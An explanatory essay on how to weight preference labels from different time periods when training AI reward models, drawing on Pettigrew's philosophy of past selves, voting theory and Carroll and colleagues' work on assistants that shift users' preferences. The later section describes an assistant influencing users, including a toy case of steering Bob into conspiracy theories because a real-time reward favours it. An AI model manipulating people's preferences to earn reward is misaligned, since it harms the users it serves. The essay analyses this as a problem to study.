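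One reason to give past preferences some weight is stability, since users may dislike a chatbot that changes its style with every fashion. Another is that earlier judgments may have been more considered. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. When she later asks for help ordering fast food, her earlier request seems to deserve some weight, even though she has withdrawn it.

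But protecting people from passing moods doesn't necessarily require counting past periods as voters. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Pettigrew suggests that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is interfering with his ability to act on them. If so, his present values also count against the call. The same distinction between changed values and interference applies to labels. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* cites evidence that doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they tire, and warns that long labeling sessions may lower the quality of labels. A developer should discount tired people's labels, old or new, because they are poor evidence of what those people prefer.

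Pettigrew's own argument for giving weight to the past relies on sacrifice. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practice and study. Then she lost interest in music and wanted to study physics, for which her schoolwork had qualified her. Pettigrew argues that she may give some weight to her earlier ambition, and may even be obliged to, because she benefits from sacrifices her past selves made for it.

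This argument hardly applies to paid labelers, because they expect wages and Pettigrew doesn't count an action as a sacrifice if the person expects compensation for it. It may apply to early users who gave feedback for free, but it wouldn't support A in the medicine project. Early labelers presumably wanted a safe answer and chose A because they didn't know about the danger, so ranking B first serves their wishes better.

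One view is that early and late labelers try to judge by the same lasting standard, and their labels differ only because they make errors. On this view, the developer should weight labels by accuracy. Pooling works, for example, if the errors are independent across options and follow the same suitable distribution, because the fit then ranks options by their mean utility (Siththaranjan and colleagues, Theorem 3.2; see section 3).

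The medicine project plausibly has a lasting standard, since a good answer should be safe and useful at any time. But the early labelers all lacked the same fact, so ten thousand more early labels would mostly repeat the mistake. The late labelers know about the study and can probably judge the older evidence too. Early labels may still help show which answer is clearer, but they shouldn't outweigh the late labels on safety.

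A lasting standard for style is less obvious. If it is clarity, a fashion for formal or chatty answers causes errors. But these errors affect all chatty answers together, so the theorem doesn't apply (section 3).

### Why label share is rarely the right weight

In these examples, the right weight for early labels depends on why people changed their minds, how long the change is likely to last, and how accurate each group of labels is. Each period's share of the labels mostly depends on when the developer had money and staff for labeling. If early labels are 60% of the total because the developer hired a large team in spring, we can't infer from that share how much spring preferences should count.

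If only current preferences counted, the early period would get zero weight, whatever its share of the labels. If past preferences also counted somewhat, the amount would need a justification, such as how long a fashion is expected to last. If the labels were instead judgments against a lasting standard, weighting each period by its share of the labels would be right as long as every label was equally accurate, because a period with twice as many labels would provide twice as much information. But if equally accurate labels also followed a Bradley-Terry model, the periods would differ only by chance, and with plenty of labels their weights would hardly affect the ranking.

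A developer can also plan data collection so that each period's share of the labels matches the weight it should have. If the developer wants the chatbot to reflect a whole year's preferences, with every month counting equally, collecting the same number of labels on each pair every month gives each month one twelfth of the votes. The decision to count months equally justifies these weights, and the collection plan implements that decision. If the labels already exist in other proportions, the developer can reweight them as in section 7, though the results will be somewhat less precise.

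### Who controls the weights

Under pooling, whoever schedules the labeling also decides how much each period counts. In the style project, suppose the developer has 600 early and 400 late labels comparing the formal answer with the chatty one. The formal answer ranks first, but slightly more than 50 extra late labels, with the same win rate as the existing late ones, would put the chatty answer ahead. A developer who watches the ranking could stop collecting labels as soon as their preferred answer takes the lead, without falsifying any. Fixing in advance either when to stop or how much each period counts would prevent this.

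The developer also chooses the labelers and the pairs they see. *Aggregation* points out that, besides uneven sampling (section 5), who labels which pairs also affects the result. A period's labels may therefore misrepresent the preferences of its time even when their number is as intended.

Labelers can influence the result by misreporting their preferences. In the 60/40 example from section 2, early labelers ranked A over B over C, but B won with a total of 1.4 against 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. If the early labelers pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, so A, their true favorite, wins with 1.2. A wins whenever more than a third of their labels comparing B with C are false.

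Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is well known to create this incentive and that standard preference learning therefore creates it too. To act on it, the early labelers in the example would have to foresee that B will be A's main rival. Later labelers may know more, because an updated chatbot or a public leaderboard can show which option is ahead. Many paid labelers probably don't care which response wins, but people with a stake in a model's ranking have an obvious motive.

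Pettigrew doesn't think this objection is a reason to avoid using the Borda count for a person's own selves, because the count would combine the selves' true rankings instead of reported ones. A developer can't use this defense, because a developer sees only the choices that labelers report.

Another voting rule wouldn't necessarily help either. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if three or more options can win and voters may have any ranking, every non-random rule for choosing a single winner either gives some voter a reason to misreport in some situation or makes one voter a dictator. *Aggregation* describes an exception for preferences with a single peak, though differences between real answers are rarely simple enough for it to apply. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each labeler likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. The developer can ask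 all the labelers for their ideal lengths and choose the median. A labeler who wants a longer answer than the median gains nothing by exaggerating, because reporting a higher number doesn't change the median.

### When the assistant has shaped later preferences

Pettigrew mentions that a Borda count among selves can also be manipulated by changing the preferences themselves. If Aneri could make herself dislike the main rival to her favorite career, her true ranking would help the favorite win. An AI assistant can similarly change its users' preferences, whether or not anyone intends it, and labels collected afterwards will record the preferences it helped to create.

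Suppose the assistant caused the change in the running example from section 3, because its answers gradually taught people to like A. Early labelers ranked C first. If the developer has 1,000 early labels for each pair, A overtakes C after about 710 late labels per pair. No labeler has misreported anything, but the late labels that changed the result reflect the assistant's influence.

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which an assistant's actions can change the reward function that describes a person's preferences. In one example, the assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but after seeing one he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one at +100. If the assistant adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total for converting him is positive from the third step, even though he objected at the start.

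They compare eight objectives for such an assistant, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
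| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the assistant | Rules out credit for improving on that course, and can still favor harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences evolve as they would without the assistant | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Can still favor influence with a quick payoff, such as clickbait |
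| Privileged reward | One chosen set of preferences | Someone has to decide which set is right |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could reach, all of which must rate the result at least as well as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A developer who counts only early labels comes closest to the initial reward. This could go wrong if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, because the assistant then has an incentive to keep him one. Retraining on newer labels may not help, since Bob may ask for more conspiracy theories.

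Carroll and colleagues also consider labels that mix several states of mind. They describe the resulting reward model as a kind of privileged reward, which may match preferences nobody could ever hold. They doubt that such an arbitrary mixture would strike the right balance, and compare it to how RLHF combines different people's preferences by Borda count. A reward model fitted to labels pooled across periods is also such a mixture, and the labeling schedule determines its weights.

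Influence isn't always bad. People use tutors and therapists partly to change. Carroll and colleagues show that telling a different story about the same numbers can make the influence on Bob look desirable. Even complete knowledge of his preferences before and after the influence therefore wouldn't settle whether it was legitimate, and pairwise labels contain much less information than that.

Two tests come from the ethics of nudging, which means steering people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people affected judge afterwards that they are better off. Pettigrew objected that manipulation could itself produce that judgment, and proposed asking whether people would approve of the nudge both before and after it. In the running example, a switch from C to A raises utility by 4 points for late labelers but lowers it by 2 for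 early ones, so it passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. A switch from C to B also fails Pettigrew's test, so only keeping C would satisfy it.

Requiring people to agree with a change both before and after it can be too strict when they learn a fact in between. The early labelers in the medicine project preferred the dangerous answer, so their original labels would count against correcting it. The developer could show them the study and ask them to compare the answers again. If they then chose B, their approval would depend on evidence they could check, and it wouldn't matter much whether they had first heard of the study from the assistant.

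There is no such evidence to show them for a change of taste. The developer could instead collect some late labels from similar people who have never used the assistant. If they also came to prefer A, the assistant probably wasn't the main cause. If they still preferred C, the assistant's influence would be a likely explanation, although people who avoid an assistant may differ from its users in other ways. Carroll and colleagues use toy examples to prove that each of the eight objectives can fail, so measuring how far a real chatbot has shifted its users' preferences would still require a comparison like this.
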